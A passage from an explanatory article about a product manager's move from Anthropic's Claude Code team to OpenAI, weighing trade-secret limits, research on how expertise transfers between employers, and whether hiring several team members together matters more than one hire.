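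For OpenAI's trial of combining Chat and Work, Wu could advise the team to check whether people understand when the agent will act and when it will only answer. That is general product judgement, which many experienced managers would offer. But if Anthropic had tested three designs for combining its own products and found that one made customers cancel, Wu might disclose a trade secret by telling OpenAI to avoid that design because of the result. Knowledge of what failed can also qualify as a trade secret.

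She could still recommend against the design for reasons that don't depend on Anthropic's test. But even she may find it hard to tell whether she dislikes it because of her general experience or because she remembers the result.

Much of what Wu knows was already public, because she had explained her methods in an essay and several interviews. OpenAI could study those without hiring her, but it could not get from them her judgement about a new case, such as whether an agent that works four times out of five is ready for people who have never used one.

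The Claude models, Claude Code's source code and the team's evals all stay at Anthropic. So do Cherny and the researchers who told Wu what the next model would do. Some of what she learned about Claude may not apply to OpenAI's models. If Claude tends to stop halfway through a job and OpenAI's model tends to carry on too long, a fix that helps Claude could make OpenAI's model carry on even longer.

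### How much know-how moves with a person

Researchers have studied this question in industries where individual performance is easier to measure. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) followed highly ranked stock analysts who changed investment banks. Analysts write reports on companies and forecast their earnings. Investors ranked the best analysts every year, so the study could compare each analyst's standing before and after a move.

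The star analysts' performance fell as soon as they moved and stayed lower for at least five years. The drop was largest for those who went to weaker banks or moved alone. For those who moved between banks of similar strength, it lasted about two years. Analysts who went to a stronger bank or took teammates with them had no significant decline.

Some of what looked like individual talent probably depended on the old bank's colleagues and resources. This explanation fits a product manager like Wu well, since her speed at Anthropic depended partly on people and tools she knew. She will probably be less effective at first in a company where she has to learn who can settle an argument.

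Analysts are still an imperfect comparison because they published work under their own names, while a product manager's results are hard to separate from their colleagues'. The study also measured how well people performed after moving, not how much their new employers learned from them.

*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Geraldine Wu, 2003) used patents to follow engineers who had left US companies for foreign ones. Geraldine Wu is a different person from Cat Wu. Knowledge was more likely to pass to the new employer when the engineer's expertise was far from what the company already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the company's main technical areas. Companies that were less tied to their own past methods also learned more.

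If that pattern holds, OpenAI might learn more from Wu about agents for people who don't program than about coding agents, where the Codex team already had its own expertise. But most product decisions never become patents, so a judgement such as "remove this prompt" could be valuable without leaving a record that a researcher could count.

### One hire or part of a team

It is reasonable to treat Wu's move as routine, because the companies recruit constantly. Human resources and recruiting staff make up 9.2 percent of employees at the leading AI developers, a higher share than at the big technology companies, according to SignalFire. Nolan reported that in June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, a leader of its Gemini models, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a day of each other.

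Anthropic has also hired several people from one team. Jumper had worked on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed him to Anthropic. If OpenAI is acquiring a team's experience by hiring from Claude Code, Anthropic has done something similar by hiring from AlphaFold.

The other view is that the hires matter more together than individually, because Wu, Shihipar and Lau did complementary jobs on Claude Code. If Wu wants an agent to ask fewer but better questions, Shihipar has already designed a tool for asking them, and Lau knows how developers reacted to earlier versions of the product.

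Groysberg and his colleagues found that analysts who moved with teammates kept up their performance, which gives this view some support. But those analysts continued to work together. Lau joined Codex's growth team and Wu works across Core Products, so the two may not meet often. The three also did not announce their moves as a group.

The three hires bring OpenAI some of the Claude Code team's shared experience, which makes them more valuable together than three unrelated hires would be. OpenAI still doesn't have Cherny or most of the team's engineers.
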